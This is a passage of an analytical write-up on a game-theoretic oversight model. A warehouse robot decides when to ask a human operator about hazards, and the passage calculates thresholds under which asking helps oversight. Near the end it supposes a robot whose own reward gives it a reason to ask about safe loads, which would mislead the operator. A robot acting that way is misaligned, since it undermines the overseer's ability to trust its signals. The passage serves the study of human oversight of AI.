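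An operator who starts at 30% needs between 1.3 and 11.2 retrievals on average to change her mind. If she starts at 1%, D is 3.93 and she needs between 28 and 38, about six or seven of which damage the load. The average loss is 840 per retrieval, so the losses total more than 23,000 before she changes her mind, even though the robot knows about the hazard throughout.

### Asking before the operator responds

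The robot can shorten this process by asking, even though the ask can't affect the operator's choice in the same round. In Tong's repeated game, she chooses between trusting and overseeing before she sees what the robot chose in that round. If she knows that the robot asks only about hazards, a single ask makes her certain of the hazard, and she can act on it from the next round on.

The first hazardous retrieval still goes ahead, and the players pay 100 for the ask as well. A careful operator then rejects every later retrieval. Tong compares this with a robot that always plays. Asking in every round costs 100 each time, whoever is on duty. It saves 840 in every round but the first if the operator is careful. With discount factor γ, the total gain is

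(b × γ × 840 − 100) / (1 − γ)

This is positive when

b > b*/γ

The threshold is higher than b* because the loss from asking comes a round before the benefit. The threshold is barely above 12% at γ = 0.99 and about 24% at γ = 0.5. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, asking gains 31,580. If the operator could respond in the same round, the gain would be 32,000. The difference of 420 is the average harm from the one hazardous retrieval she fails to stop.

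Tong's robot keeps asking even after an easygoing operator has made it clear that she doesn't mind the hazard, which Tong describes as deliberately suboptimal. Suppose the robot instead stops asking as soon as the operator accepts a retrieval that she knows to be hazardous, so that it asks partly to find out what she values. By the formula above, at γ = 0.99 the robot gains 73,160 with a careful operator and now loses only 199, from two asks, with an easygoing one. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a careful operator is above about 0.3%, instead of 12%.

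Tong leaves open whether it is better to signal or to wait for an accident. We can compare the two for the warehouse by assuming that the operator is careful and that the robot asks in every round once she has seen an accident. Signalling loses an extra 100 in the first round. It helps only if that retrieval ends without an accident, which has a 10% chance, because an accident would have convinced her anyway. At γ = 0.99, waiting is better by about 19.

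This result depends on how often a hazardous retrieval causes an accident. If it did so only half the time, with the same average harm, signalling would be better by about 625. The two options are equally good when the accident rate is about 88%. Asking early is therefore most useful for a hazard that often stays hidden because no accident occurs.

### What the model leaves out

Tong's warehouse returns to normal after every round, and only the players' beliefs carry over. A fallen load doesn't block the aisle or injure anybody, and a rejection cancels one retrieval without switching off the robot. In the Oversight Game, an action can lead to a worse state and a shutdown can be permanent. Tong left out these features to get exact results, but learning from accidents looks much less attractive if the first one could do permanent damage.

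The shared payoff also matters because it removes any reason for the robot to mislead the operator. Suppose the robot's own reward counted every completed retrieval as a loss of 300 for wear, and each ask as a loss of 100. If careful operators reject whatever it asks about, asking avoids an average of 150 in wear, which is more than the 100 it loses by asking, so the robot would ask about safe loads too. The operator would then learn nothing from its asks and have no reason to act on them.

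Tong's thresholds also assume that the hazard and the operator's values are unrelated. But a warehouse might put its careful operators where loads are more likely to fall. If careful operators faced hazards 40% of the time and easygoing ones 20%, the overall rate would still be 30%. Yet a careful operator would expect 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 840 = −78 from a retrieval, so even a myopic one would oversee, and the avoidable harm would disappear. Tong lists the general case as an open problem, along with the best policy for a robot that can combine asking with waiting.

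The paper contains proofs and a worked example but no experiment testing whether people treat an ask as a warning. In the Anthropic test that Willison describes, the dangerous command came after a series of harmless requests. Tong's model predicts that an ask will have little effect in that situation.
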